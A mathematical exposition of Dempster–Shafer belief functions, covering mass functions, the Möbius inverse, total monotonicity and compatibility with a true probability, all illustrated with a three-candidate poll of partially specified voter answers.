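# Belief functions and compatibility with a true probability

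## Probability, ignorance and an incomplete poll

Dempster–Shafer theory is a mathematical theory of partial belief, meant for evidence that is trustworthy but unspecific. Ordinary probability divides one unit of belief among single possibilities, whereas a belief function, the theory's central object, divides it among sets of possibilities. A portion assigned to a set stays with the whole set until further evidence divides it. For example, someone who half trusts a witness's report that one of two brothers broke a window can put half a unit on "one of the brothers" and nothing on either brother alone. The other half stays on the set of all suspects.

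Alain Chateauneuf, a decision theorist at the University of Paris I, calls a belief function compatible with a probability when the probability of every event is at least the belief in it. This notion suits anyone who thinks that a question has a true probability and that the evidence gives only a rough idea of it. But only some meanings of the word "probability" allow for a true probability.

### States, events and additivity

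A state is one of the possible answers to a question. Exactly one state is true, and the set of all states, S, is finite here. An event is a subset of S, and it occurs if the true state belongs to it. If the question is which of three candidates a voter chooses, S is {a, b, c}, and there are eight events: the empty set, the three single candidates, the three pairs, and S itself. The event {a, b} occurs if the voter chooses a or b.

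A probability p gives every event a number, subject to three rules that go back to the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov in 1933. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) sets them out, no event gets a negative number, S gets 1, and for any two events A and B with no state in common,

p(A or B) = p(A) + p(B).

This last rule is additivity. With a fair die, the probability of an even number is 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/2. If two events overlap, adding their probabilities counts the shared states twice, so we subtract the probability of those states once. For example, "odd or less than 4" has probability 1/2 + 1/2 − 2/6 = 4/6, because 1 and 3 belong to both events.

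The probabilities of the single states therefore determine all the others. In the election, three numbers that add up to 1 determine the probabilities of all eight events. It also follows that p(not A) = 1 − p(A), which makes ignorance awkward to represent. A person with no evidence for or against A must still give A and not A probabilities that sum to 1, whereas a belief function can give 0 to both.

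### Three things called probability

Kolmogorov's rules don't specify what a probability measures. Lengths and weights also satisfy them when rescaled to total 1. Three meanings of probability matter for belief functions.

A probability may be a person's degree of belief. If a voter is 70% confident that candidate a will win, that probability is a fact about the voter. Someone with different evidence or a different temperament may have a different probability.

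A probability may also be a physical chance. A radium atom has a probability of roughly 0.0004 of decaying within a year, regardless of what anyone believes.

A probability may also be a share in a population, the fraction of a group's members that have some attribute. Some philosophers, including the nineteenth-century logician John Venn, have held that probability is nothing more than this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which treats frequencies as one account of physical probability, lists difficulties with this view. If a coin is tossed exactly once, the share of its tosses that land heads is either one or zero, however fair the coin is. Many shares also have nothing to do with chance. Of the entry's author, the Eiffel Tower, a sandcastle and Mount Everest, half are under seven feet tall, but nobody would call that the author's probability of being short. A share is therefore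 a poor definition of chance, but it is still a definite number and obeys all three rules.

The additivity of vote shares follows from counting. Nobody votes for both a and b, so the number of voters for "a or b" is the number for a plus the number for b. Additivity for degrees of belief needs an argument, and not everyone accepts the arguments that have been offered. In *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40* (2016), the statistician Glenn Shafer, whose 1976 book gave the theory its present form, recalls that he found the rules of probability convincing for frequencies and chances but not for degrees of belief.

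A chance or a share could be a "true probability", since both are independent of anyone's opinion and an opinion can be wrong about them. A degree of belief is a worse candidate. It can be unreasonable, but there is usually no further number for it to match. The exception is a strict form of objective Bayesianism, according to which a body of evidence permits exactly one degree of belief in each event. If that number exists, there is some case for calling it a true probability.

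The three meanings are easy to confuse because they often give the same number. If 45% of an electorate votes for a, and someone draws a voter by a fair lottery, the chance of drawing an a-voter is 45%, and a person who knows only the share and the method of drawing would reasonably be 45% confident that the voter drawn is an a-voter.

### The poll

In the worked example, which uses shares, a pollster asks every voter in a town which of three candidates, a, b or c, they will vote for. Some voters name one candidate, others name only a set that contains their choice, and some say nothing.

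| Answer | Share of voters |
|---|---|
| a | 30% |
| b | 10% |
| a or b | 20% |
| b or c | 20% |
| nothing | 20% |

Every voter casts one vote, for a, b or c, and nobody misleads the pollster: whoever answers "a or b" does vote for one of those two. Silence rules nothing out, so it amounts to naming all three candidates. The true shares are the fractions of the electorate that vote for each candidate. They exist, and they add up to 100%. The answers are correct but incomplete. (Anyone who doubts that there is yet a fact about how an undecided person will vote can suppose that all the ballots are already in the post and that some voters prefer not to disclose theirs.)

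The example is a smaller version of one in Philippe Smets's *About Updating* (Smets, 2013), which first appeared in 1991. Smets imagined 100 voters and five candidates, with a poll on Monday and an election on Sunday, and allowed opinions only to become more specific in between. He too polled the whole population, to avoid sampling error, and wrote of "proportions" because "probability" has too many definitions.

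The answers set only lower and upper bounds on each candidate's true share. The 30% who named a alone will vote for a, so a's share is at least 30%. It could reach 70% if the 20% who said "a or b" and the silent 20% all vote for a too. It cannot go higher, because the other 30% of voters, who said "b" or "b or c", have excluded a. The same reasoning puts b's share between 10% and 70%, and c's between 0% and 40%.

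The candidates cannot all reach their upper limits at once. If a gets 70%, b and c share the remaining 30%, and at least 10 percentage points of that go to b.

The guaranteed share of a is 30% and that of b is 10%, but together they are guaranteed 60%, because the 20% of voters who said "a or b" must go to one or the other but are not guaranteed to either. The guaranteed minimums are therefore not additive, although every possible set of true shares is.

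The answers do not determine who wins. Even c, whom nobody named alone, could come first. If all the voters who might choose c do so, and everyone who said "a or b" chooses b, then c gets 40% and the other two get 30% each. But c cannot get a majority, and a cannot get less than 30%. These two conclusions assume only that the answers are correct.

### What ordinary polls do with vague answers

Most polls do not collect such answers. An undecided respondent can pick a party more or less arbitrarily, drop out, or tick "don't know". In *Consideration Set Sampling to Analyze Undecided Respondents*, Kreiss and Augustin (2023) argue that each of these either introduces error or throws information away. Before the 2021 German federal election, they worked with the polling institute Civey on a poll that asked respondents whether they were certain of their vote, and asked those who were not to name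 all the parties they were still considering.

In *Towards a Paradigmatic Shift in Pre-election Polling Adequately Including Still Undecided Voters*, Kreiss and Augustin (2021) report that 1,311 of 5,076 respondents named several parties two months before the vote, 837 of 5,001 one month before, and 533 of 4,730 in the final week. The later paper gives 22.8% for the earliest of these polls, although the counts imply 25.8%. Most of the undecided in the last poll hesitated between two parties, most often the Social Democrats and the Greens.

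The usual practice is to leave such people out. In the small poll, that leaves the 40% of voters who named a single candidate. Three quarters of them named a, so the forecast is 75% for a, 25% for b and 0% for c. The discarded answers show that this forecast is impossible, because a cannot get more than 70%.

A less drastic method is to assume that undecided voters choose within the set they have named as decided voters do. Kreiss and Augustin did this for the German data, using age, sex and other characteristics. A crude version for the small poll splits the "a or b" voters and the silent voters three to one between a and b, the ratio among decided voters, and gives all the "b or c" voters to b, because no decided voter chose c. This gives 60% for a, 40% for b and still nothing for c. These shares are at least possible. Whether they are right depends on an assumption that the poll cannot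 test, because it contains no information on how people choose within their sets. Dividing the silent voters equally among the candidates because nothing is known about them also relies on an assumption that the poll cannot test.

The German data give some reason for caution about assuming that undecided voters resemble decided ones. In Kreiss and Augustin's model, voters over 65 were much less likely to be undecided between the Social Democrats and the Greens, but there was no such drop among voters who had decided on either party.

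Weaker assumptions give less precision but are more likely to hold. Kreiss and Augustin also tried assuming that at least 20% and at most 80% of each undecided group would choose any given party in its set. In the small poll, this narrows a's range from 30–70% to 38–62%. Without this assumption, the range runs from the worst case to the best, and Kreiss and Augustin call these limits the Dempster bounds. Even wide bounds can be useful. In the final German poll, sampling error aside, two of the party coalitions under discussion reached half the seats however the undecided voted, partly because a voter undecided between two parties counts as a certain vote for a coalition of both.

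All this treats a set of parties as an incomplete report of one eventual choice. Kreiss and Augustin call this the epistemic view and contrast it with an ontic view, on which hesitating between two parties is a political position in its own right. On the ontic view, there is nothing more precise to estimate than the share of people who say "a or b". The small poll depends on the epistemic view, because otherwise there would be no true shares for its vague answers to be compatible with.

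### Where the theory came from

The bounds are named after Arthur Dempster, a Harvard statistician who in the 1960s was trying to repair R. A. Fisher's method for drawing probabilities about an unknown quantity directly from observations. *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping* (Dempster, 1967) considers a rule that assigns to each element of one space a set of elements of another, and shows how a probability on the first space yields upper and lower probabilities on the second. In the poll, the first space is the electorate, the second is the set of candidates, and the rule assigns to each voter the candidates that voter has not excluded. Shafer began studying Dempster's articles as a graduate student in 1971. In a dissertation and then in the book *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* (1976), Shafer renamed the lower probabilities degrees of belief, and has since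 held that reading them as bounds on an unknown probability means adopting a different theory. The book started as an article about weights of evidence and grew because the preliminaries needed so much explaining. Readers took up the preliminaries instead, as Shafer notes with some dismay in *Foreword*, and the name "Dempster–Shafer theory" dates from a 1981 article by J. A. Barnett that brought them into artificial intelligence.

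Decision theorists came to the subject later. Chateauneuf and Jaffray studied which probabilities are at least as large, on every event, as a given function that need not be additive, which is the mathematical question behind compatibility. They did so in *Derivation of some results on monotone capacities by Mobius inversion* (1987) and *Some characterizations of lower probabilities and other monotone capacities* (1989). Jean-Yves Jaffray extended standard expected utility theory to belief functions in *Linear utility theory for belief functions* (1989). An example in *Decision Making with Belief Functions* (Jaffray and Wakker, 1994) has the same structure as the poll. A shopkeeper knows that 60% of customers own a cheap television, 30% a medium-priced one and 10% an expensive one, and that people who replace a set either stay in their price range or move up by one. So at least 10% and at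 most 40% will buy an expensive set, and the shopkeeper has no information about where in that range the figure lies. Chateauneuf wrote about combining compatible belief functions in 1994, in the volume for which Shafer wrote the foreword.

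## Mass functions and belief functions, and how each determines the other

The guaranteed shares in the poll are not additive, but they come from the percentages of the electorate that gave each of the five answers. Those percentages sum to 100 because every voter gave exactly one answer, counting silence as an answer. Every belief function on a finite set has this structure. Its values need not be additive, but they come from weights on sets of states, and those weights sum to 1.

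### Masses, beliefs and plausibilities

A mass function m, which Shafer called a "basic probability assignment", gives each non-empty subset of S a weight of zero or more, and the weights sum to 1. A subset with positive mass is a focal set. With ab as shorthand for {a, b}, and so on, the poll's five focal sets have masses m(a) = 0.3, m(b) = 0.1, m(ab) = 0.2, m(bc) = 0.2 and m(S) = 0.2. The 0.2 on S represents the silent voters. The subsets c and ac have mass 0 because nobody gave those answers.

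The mass of 0.2 on ab is the share of voters who answered exactly "a or b". It leaves out those who answered "a", although their votes also go to a or b, so the mass of an event is not its probability. A set can have less mass than one of its subsets, as ab has less than a.

To find how much support an event has in total, add up the masses of all the focal sets inside it. This total is the belief in the event:

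Bel(A) = Σ m(B), summed over all B ⊆ A.

The symbol ⊆ means "is a subset of", and a set counts as a subset of itself. The plausibility of an event also includes the focal sets that only overlap with it:

Pl(A) = Σ m(B), summed over all B that share at least one state with A.

For the poll, these definitions give:

| Event | m | Bel | Pl |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
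| c | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| ab | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| ac | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| bc | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| S | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |

For example, Bel(ab) is 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.6, from the voters who said "a", "b" or "a or b". Pl(c) is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, from those who said "b or c" and those who said nothing. For a single candidate, Bel and Pl are the lower and upper limits that the answers earlier placed on that candidate's true share.

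A focal set that shares no state with A lies entirely inside "not A". So Pl(A) = 1 − Bel(not A), and knowing either function for every event is enough to work out the other. Belief never exceeds plausibility, because a non-empty set inside A also overlaps with A. The difference between them is the mass of the focal sets that lie partly inside A and partly outside it. For candidate a, this is the 0.4 from voters who said "a or b" or said nothing.

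### A probability carried through a mapping

Dempster obtained the same functions without starting from masses. In ordinary probability theory, a function can carry a probability from one space to another. Suppes and Zanotti (1977), in *On Using Random Relations to Generate Upper and Lower Probabilities*, give the example of a hundred coin flips. There are 2^100 sequences of heads and tails, and counting the heads in each one carries their probabilities over to the 101 numbers from 0 to 100.

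Dempster's multivalued mapping, Γ, assigns to each element ω of the first space a non-empty set of states Γ(ω) instead of a single state. If P is a probability on the first space, then

- m(B) = P(Γ(ω) = B),
- Bel(A) = P(Γ(ω) ⊆ A),
- Pl(A) = P(Γ(ω) shares a state with A).

In the poll, ω is a voter, Γ(ω) is the set of candidates in that voter's answer, and P assigns every voter the same probability. Many writers call Γ a random set because choosing a voter at random also chooses a set of candidates.

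Suppes and Zanotti illustrate the construction with two fair coins, one new and one badly worn. An observer wants to know the number of heads and never misreads the new coin, but can easily misread the worn one. If the new coin shows heads, the number of heads could be 1 or 2, whatever the worn coin seems to show. If the new coin shows tails, it could be 0 or 1. Each case has probability 1/2, so the mass function puts 1/2 on {1, 2} and 1/2 on {0, 1}. The belief in exactly one head is 0 and its plausibility is 1. The belief in no heads is 0 and its plausibility is 1/2. Suppes and Zanotti remark that a strict Bayesian would add a probability of misreading the worn coin, and would then have an ordinary probability for each number of heads.

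Every mass function on a finite set comes from some mapping of this type. In one such mapping, the first space consists of the focal sets, each focal set has its mass as its probability, and each maps to itself. The mapping is not unique, because if two voters swap answers, Γ changes but m does not. A mass function records how many voters gave each answer, but not which voters gave it.

Denœux (2021), in *Uncertainty Analysis using Belief Functions*, warns that the term "random set" may mislead, because in many applications nobody draws a set at random. There is one correct answer, and the meaning of the evidence about it depends on chance. On this reading, Bel(A) is the probability that the evidence implies A, and Pl(A) is the probability that it does not contradict A.

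### Recovering the masses

Suppose the pollster publishes only the beliefs. A reader can reconstruct the masses from them, starting with the smallest events. The only non-empty subset of a is a itself, so m(a) = Bel(a) = 0.3, and likewise m(b) = 0.1. The belief in ab is the sum of m(a), m(b) and m(ab), so m(ab) = 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Once the reader has the masses of all the pairs, m(S) is 1 minus the sum of the masses already found. Each step allows only one value, so two different mass functions cannot have the same belief function.

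A formula gives the mass of any event directly:

m(A) = Σ (−1)^(|A|−|B|) Bel(B), summed over all B ⊆ A.

Here |A| is the number of states in A. The sign is plus if B lacks an even number of A's states and minus if it lacks an odd number. The weights that this formula produces are the Möbius inverse of Bel, a notion from combinatorics. For the poll,

m(ab) = Bel(ab) − Bel(a) − Bel(b) = 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2,

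and

m(S) = Bel(S) − Bel(ab) − Bel(ac) − Bel(bc) + Bel(a) + Bel(b) + Bel(c)
= 1 − 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.2.

The empty set also belongs in both sums, but its belief is 0.

The proof uses the principle of inclusion and exclusion, which extends to any number of sets the familiar rule that one must subtract what one has counted twice. Let x₁, …, xₙ be the states in A, and let Aᵢ be A without xᵢ. Any subset of A other than A itself lacks at least one of these states, so it lies inside at least one Aᵢ. Therefore

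m(A) = Bel(A) − (the mass of all focal sets inside at least one Aᵢ).

To find the mass in brackets, begin with Bel(A₁) + … + Bel(Aₙ). If a focal set lacks both x₁ and x₂, it lies inside both A₁ and A₂, and this sum counts it twice. So subtract the belief in the intersection of every two Aᵢ, then add the belief in the intersection of every three, and so on. Consider a focal set that lacks exactly r of A's states. The first sum counts it r times, the next removes it r(r−1)/2 times, and in all it contributes

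r − C(r, 2) + C(r, 3) − … = 1 − (1 − 1)^r = 1

times its mass, where C(r, j) is the number of ways to choose j things from r. Each focal set thus counts exactly once, as it should. The intersections of the Aᵢ are simply A with one, two, three or more states removed, so putting the sum into the equation for m(A) gives the Möbius formula.

An exercise sheet from NC State (2022) gives an algebraic version of the proof. Students substitute the definition of Bel into the formula and swap the order of the two sums. The alternating signs then cancel every term except m(A).

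Neither proof requires the masses to be positive. Any function v on events with v(∅) = 0, where ∅ is the empty set, has exactly one set of Möbius weights that add up to it. Asano and Kojima (2022), in *Choquet Integrals and Belief Functions*, trace this fact to Lloyd Shapley's 1953 work on cooperative games. In Shapley's terms, v is a weighted sum of "unanimity games", functions that give 1 to every event containing some fixed set T and 0 to every other event. Such a function describes the beliefs of a person who is certain that the true state is in T and knows nothing else. If v is a belief function, the weights are its masses, so v is a weighted average of these simple states of knowledge.

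A capacity is a function on events that is 0 on the empty set and 1 on S, and never decreases when an event grows. Every belief function is a capacity, but other capacities can have weights that are negative or greater than 1. *Exact bounds of the Möbius inverse of monotone set functions* (2015) determines how large and how small the weights can be. The extreme cases include capacities that are 1 on every event with at least a certain number of states and 0 on all smaller events. With three states, if every pair gets 1 and every single state gets 0, the weight of S is 1 − 3 = −2. With five states, if every event of three or more states gets 1 and all smaller ones get 0, the weight of S is 1 − 5 + 10 = 6.

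### Monotonicity of every order

The weights also show which capacities are belief functions, but there is a test that uses only the values of the capacity itself. For any two events, a probability satisfies

p(A ∪ B) = p(A) + p(B) − p(A ∩ B),

where A ∪ B is the event that A or B occurs and A ∩ B the event that both do. A capacity v is monotone of order 2 if, for all A and B, the left side is at least as large as the right:

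v(A ∪ B) ≥ v(A) + v(B) − v(A ∩ B).

Order 3 requires the corresponding inequality for three events:

v(A ∪ B ∪ C) ≥ v(A) + v(B) + v(C) − v(A ∩ B) − v(A ∩ C) − v(B ∩ C) + v(A ∩ B ∩ C).

In general, v is monotone of order k if, for any events A₁, …, Aₖ,

v(A₁ ∪ … ∪ Aₖ) ≥ Σ (−1)^(|I|+1) v(∩ Aᵢ for i in I), summed over all non-empty I ⊆ {1, …, k}.

It is monotone of infinite order, or totally monotone, if this holds for every k ≥ 2. Each order implies the lower ones, since the list may repeat an event. For a probability, these inequalities are all equalities.

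In the poll, Bel(ab) exceeds Bel(a) + Bel(b) by 0.2, which is the mass of ab. For the overlapping events ab and bc, the left side is Bel(S) = 1 and the right side is 0.6 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.8. The difference is again 0.2, which is now the mass of S. Both results follow from an identity that Asano and Kojima credit to Chateauneuf and Jaffray: the left side minus the right side always equals the total mass of the sets that lie inside the union of the events but not inside any one of them. This is because, as before, the right side counts a set's mass exactly once if the set lies inside at least one of the events, and not at all otherwise.

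Shafer's theorem states that a capacity is a belief function exactly when it is monotone of every order. By the identity, if no weight is negative, the left side of each inequality is never smaller than the right, so all the inequalities hold. For the converse, suppose they all hold, and let A be an event with at least two states. The events obtained by removing a single state from A have union A, and the only subset of A that lies inside none of them is A itself. The difference between the two sides of the inequality for these events is therefore m(A), which cannot be negative. The weight of a single state is its capacity, so it cannot be negative either. The proof uses at most as many events as there are states, so with n states it is enough to check order n.

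Shafer first defined belief functions by these inequalities. As Shafer recalls, Dempster had noticed that lower probabilities have these inclusion-exclusion properties, and Shafer's dissertation took them as axioms to give the theory the same independence that Kolmogorov's axioms give probability. The dissertation also showed that every function satisfying the axioms comes from a probability through a mapping. Shafer thought this was its most important result, but discovered a couple of years later that André Revuz, a student of the French mathematician Gustave Choquet, had published it long before. Suppes and Zanotti state the result as two theorems, that every mapping generates a capacity of infinite order and that every capacity of infinite order has a mapping that generates it.

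Chateauneuf and Jaffray also characterised the finite orders by their Möbius weights. Order 2, for instance, allows some negative weights, but requires that for any two states x and y and any event T containing both, the weights of the subsets of T that contain x and y sum to at least zero.

### No candidate above one half

Many reasonable bounds on probabilities do not form a belief function. Suppose a newspaper reports only that none of the three candidates received more than half the votes. Any one candidate may have received nothing, because the other two could have received half each. The lower bound for each single candidate is therefore 0. Any two candidates together received at least half, because the third received at most half. So v is 0 on single states, 1/2 on pairs and 1 on S. The Möbius weights are

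m(ab) = m(ac) = m(bc) = 1/2 − 0 − 0 = 1/2,

m(S) = 1 − 3 × 1/2 + 3 × 0 = −1/2.

The weights sum to 1, but one is negative, so v is not a belief function. It satisfies the inequality of order 2. For ab and bc, for example, both sides equal 1. But the inequality of order 3 fails for the three pairs, because v of their union is 1 and the right side is 3/2.

If these bounds came from a poll, half the voters must have answered exactly "a or b", because half the votes are certain to go to a or b, but none is certain to go to a and none to b. By the same argument, half must have answered "a or c" and half "b or c". These three groups would add up to 150% of the voters, so no set of answers could give exactly the bounds in the newspaper's report, even though the report is coherent and many election results would agree with it.

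Here v(A) is a lower probability, the smallest probability that any member of a set of probabilities gives to A. Suppes and Zanotti point out that lower probabilities are not in general capacities of infinite order. The lower probabilities that Suppes derived in 1974 for approximate measurement are in general not even of order 2. People disagree about what conditions a function must satisfy to count as a lower probability, but according to *Generalizing Jeffrey Conditionalization* (2013) nobody would restrict the term to belief functions.

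Upper and lower limits on single states sometimes give a belief function. NC State's exercise sheet has three states with limits of 0.45 to 0.55, 0.15 to 0.20 and 0.30 to 0.40. The lower bound on a pair is 1 minus the upper limit of the remaining state, which gives 0.60 for the first and second states, 0.80 for the first and third, and 0.45 for the second and third. The Möbius formula puts 0.45, 0.15 and 0.30 on the single states, 0.05 on the first and third together, 0.05 on all three, and 0 on the other two pairs. None of these weights is negative, so the lower bounds form a belief function. A poll could produce the same limits if 90% of voters each named a single candidate, 5% named both the first and third, and 5% said nothing.

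The formula also settles some cases that are hard to judge by eye, such as whether raising every probability to the power k gives a belief function. If k is a whole number, it does, because p(A)^k is the probability that k independent draws all land in A. The set of outcomes drawn plays the part of Γ(ω). *The law of large numbers for non-additive capacities without continuity* (2026) shows that powers above 1 are always monotone of order 2, but says it is uncertain whether fractional powers are monotone of every order. Not all of them are, since with three equally likely states and the power 1.5, the weight of S is 1 − 3 × (2/3)^1.5 + 3 × (1/3)^1.5, or about −0.06.

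### Some special cases

If all the focal sets are single states, Bel is an ordinary probability. Belief then equals plausibility, because a single state cannot lie partly inside an event. Conversely, an additive belief function has no mass on larger sets, because the masses of the single states already sum to 1. Many authors call such belief functions Bayesian.

The vacuous belief function is at the other extreme and puts all its mass on S. Every event except S has belief 0, and every event except the empty set has plausibility 1. Asano and Kojima illustrate the contrast with Shafer's example of a vase that may be a genuine product of the Ming dynasty or a counterfeit. A novice who knows nothing about Chinese pottery puts mass 1 on {genuine, counterfeit}. An expert who has studied the vase and finds the evidence evenly balanced puts 0.5 on "genuine" and 0.5 on "counterfeit". Someone between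 the two might put 0.2 on each and 0.6 on the pair. A single probability of one half for "genuine" would not distinguish the expert from the novice.

A simple support function has at most two focal sets, some event A and S. It suits a single report from an imperfect source. *Introduction to belief functions* (Pichon, 2025) gives an example in which an attack is imminent on one of two cities or three military bases. An ally sends word that the target is a particular city or a particular base, but the communication link is broken with probability 0.1, in which case the message means nothing. The mapping sends "working" to the two places in the message and "broken" to all five, so these sets have masses 0.9 and 0.1. The belief that the target is one of the other three places is 0, not 0.1, because a broken link gives no reason to think the message false.

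Focal sets may also be nested, each inside the next. Suppose that 50% of voters say "a", 30% say "a or b" and 20% say nothing. Then Pl(a) = 1, Pl(b) = 0.5 and Pl(c) = 0.2, and the plausibility of an event is always that of its most plausible state. Pl(bc), for example, is 0.5. In general, nested focal sets give

Pl(A ∪ B) = max(Pl(A), Pl(B)) and Bel(A ∩ B) = min(Bel(A), Bel(B)).

The plausibilities of the single states therefore determine everything else. Denœux explains that the masses can be recovered by ordering the states from most to least plausible and taking the differences: 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for a, 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 for ab, and the remaining 0.2 for S. Functions of this kind are the basis of possibility theory, which Lotfi Zadeh introduced and in which Pl is called possibility and Bel necessity. Nested evidence never supports both an event and its opposite, because A and "not A" have nothing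 in common and the smaller of their two beliefs must be 0. The original poll gives belief 0.3 to a and 0.3 to its opposite, bc, so its focal sets cannot be nested.

### Computing one from the other

A probability on n states needs n − 1 numbers, since the last follows from the rest. A mass function may need 2^n − 2, which is 6 for three states and more than a million for twenty. Calculating every belief directly from the definition takes even more work, because it means going through every pair of sets B ⊆ A. There are 3^n such pairs, because each state can be in both sets, in A only, or in neither.

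*Computational Aspects of the Möbius Transform* (Kennes and Smets, 2013) describes a faster method, which takes the states one at a time. For state a, it goes through every event that contains a and adds to its number the current number for the same event without a. It then does the same for b, and then for c. Each row of the table below shows the numbers for the poll after one more step.

| | a | b | ab | c | ac | bc | S |
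|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| masses | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| after a | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| after b | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| after c | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |

The last row contains the beliefs. The method works because the mass of B can reach a larger set A by only one route, adding the missing states in their fixed order, so it is counted exactly once. Each state belongs to half of all events, so each of the n steps takes 2^(n−1) additions, for a total of n·2^(n−1). Leaving out the empty set, which has no mass, saves n additions.

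With ten states, the direct method takes 57,002 additions and the fast one 5,110. With twenty, the fast method needs about 10.5 million, roughly 1/330 as many as the direct one. Kennes and Smets proved that no method that works by passing numbers from set to set and adding them can use fewer additions. The fast method also converts beliefs to masses if each addition is replaced with a subtraction. The contribution of B's belief to A's mass then changes sign once for every state that A has and B lacks, which produces the signs in the Möbius formula.

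The method also suggests that the theory depends on which events contain which others, and Grabisch (2008), in *Belief functions on lattices*, developed it on that basis. Some collections of events do not include every subset. In politics, for instance, some coalitions of parties cannot form. Masses and beliefs still make sense if any two members of the collection have a smallest member containing both and a largest member contained in both, and the beliefs still determine the masses. But the coefficients in the inverse formula depend on the collection and need not follow the usual pattern of plus and minus one.

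### Infinitely many states

With infinitely many states, the mapping still works but there may be no masses. Suppose someone draws a number uniformly from 0 to 1 and reports only an interval of length 0.1 around it. The probability that the interval lies inside A is a well-defined belief, but every particular interval has probability zero, so there are no focal sets. Doria (2025), in *Hausdorff Outer Measures and the Representation of Coherent Upper Conditional Previsions*, describes a more abstract substitute for the masses, a Möbius transform that is a measure on functions instead of a list of weights on sets. These functions take only the values 0 and 1 and are monotone of order 2. On a finite S, they are exactly Shapley's unanimity games, one for each non-empty set, so the measure reduces to the ordinary masses. On an infinite S there are others. One gives 1 to an event if, for some number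 b above 1/2, the event contains every number strictly between 1/2 and b. It corresponds to no set T, because T would have to lie inside every such interval, and no number is in all of them. The measure is non-negative exactly when the original function is monotone of every order, so Shafer's theorem still holds in this form.

Beliefs on an infinite set can also jump at a limit. Let S be all the numbers from 0 up to but not including 1, and let Bel be vacuous. The belief that the true number is below 1 − 1/n is 0 for every n, yet together these events cover all of S, which has belief 1. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025) includes continuity in its definition of a capacity. This condition rules out such jumps, and therefore this vacuous belief function, but the paper notes that finite spaces do not need it. *Lusin and pseudo-Lusin theorems for monotone measures* (2026) identifies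 a large class of mappings for which beliefs do not jump as events grow: those where every Γ(ω) is finite. If a growing sequence of events eventually covers each of finitely many points, then from some stage on it covers them all.

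## When a belief function is compatible with a probability

When the town counts its votes, the true shares must meet every minimum that the answers guarantee. A count of 50% for a, 30% for b and 20% for c meets them all. Candidates a and b together have 80%, above their guaranteed 60%, and each of the other two pairs has more than its guaranteed 30%.

### The core

The core of a belief function Bel is the set of all probabilities p such that p(A) ≥ Bel(A) for every event A. Chateauneuf calls Bel compatible with p when p lies in this core. The term is still used this way, for example in *Robust optimization with belief functions* (2023). Chateauneuf also calls two belief functions compatible when their cores share a probability.

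The term "core" comes from the theory of cooperative games, where v(A) is the amount a coalition A can secure for itself. Shapley (1965), in *Notes on N-Person Games VII*, describes the core as the set of outcomes that no coalition can block. A division of the winnings is in the core if every coalition gets at least as much as it could secure alone. In the poll, the candidates are the players and the votes are the winnings.

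The definition mentions only lower bounds, but they imply the upper ones. If p is in the core, then

p(A) = 1 − p(not A) ≤ 1 − Bel(not A) = Pl(A).

Shares can meet the minimum for each candidate and still be incompatible with the belief function. For example, shares of 0.3 for a, 0.2 for b and 0.5 for c give each candidate at least its guaranteed minimum. But a and b together have only 0.5, less than the 0.6 the answers guarantee them. Equivalently, c's share of 0.5 exceeds its plausibility of 0.4.

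With three states, it is enough to check the minimum and maximum for each state, because every event other than the empty set and S is a single state or the complement of one. With four states, this check may not be enough. Suppose half the voters say "1 or 2" and the other half say "3 or 4". Each candidate can then get anything from 0 to 50%. The shares (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) are within these limits, but they give nothing to candidates 3 and 4, who must get half the vote between them.

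*The intersection probability* (Cuzzolin, 2022) gives the smallest possible probability of an event A when each state x has a probability between l(x) and u(x). It is the larger of two numbers: the sum of l(x) over the states in A, and 1 minus the sum of u(x) over the states outside A. For {3, 4}, these are 0 and 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The limits on single candidates therefore allow 3 and 4 to receive no votes at all, while the answers guarantee them half the votes together. A newspaper that printed only a range for each candidate would leave out this guarantee.

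### Allocating the masses

There is another way to ask whether a count is possible. Each voter votes for someone in the set that he or she named, so the count must come from some division of each group of voters among the candidates in its answer. An allocation is a division of this kind. Denœux (2018), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions: a Review*, defines it as a function a(x, B) ≥ 0, the part of the mass of B that goes to the state x in B, such that

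Σ a(x, B) = m(B), summed over all x in B.

The allocation then produces the probability

p(x) = Σ a(x, B), summed over all B that contain x.

The central theorem about compatibility, which goes back to Dempster, is that Bel is compatible with p exactly when some allocation produces p.

For the shares (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), one such allocation sends all the "a or b" voters to a, all the "b or c" voters to b, and all the silent voters to c. Candidate a then has 0.3 + 0.2, b has 0.1 + 0.2 and c has 0.2. The shares are the same if the "a or b" voters all choose b, the "b or c" voters all choose c and the silent voters all choose a. They are also the same if the "a or b" voters all choose a, the "b or c" voters all choose c and the silent voters all choose b. So someone who knows both the answers and the final count may still not know whether the silent voters all voted for a, all for b or all for c.

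One direction of the theorem is easy to prove. Suppose an allocation produces p, and let A be any event. If a focal set lies inside A, all its mass goes to states in A. The total mass of such sets is Bel(A), so p(A) is at least Bel(A).

Conversely, suppose that p(A) ≥ Bel(A) for every event A. To construct an allocation that produces p, we distribute the mass of each focal set among the states in that set, placing as much mass in total as possible without putting more than p(x) on any state x. If all the mass is placed, each state x holds exactly p(x), because the masses and the probabilities both sum to 1, so the allocation produces p. It remains to show that no mass is left over.

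Assigning some of the mass badly can make the rest seem impossible to place when it is not. Suppose the shares are (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). The voters who said "a" fill a's share. If the silent voters are assigned to b, they and the voters who said "b" fill b's share, which leaves no room for the "a or b" voters. But c still has room, so the silent voters can move from b to c, and the "a or b" voters can then go to b. Some cases need a longer chain of such moves.

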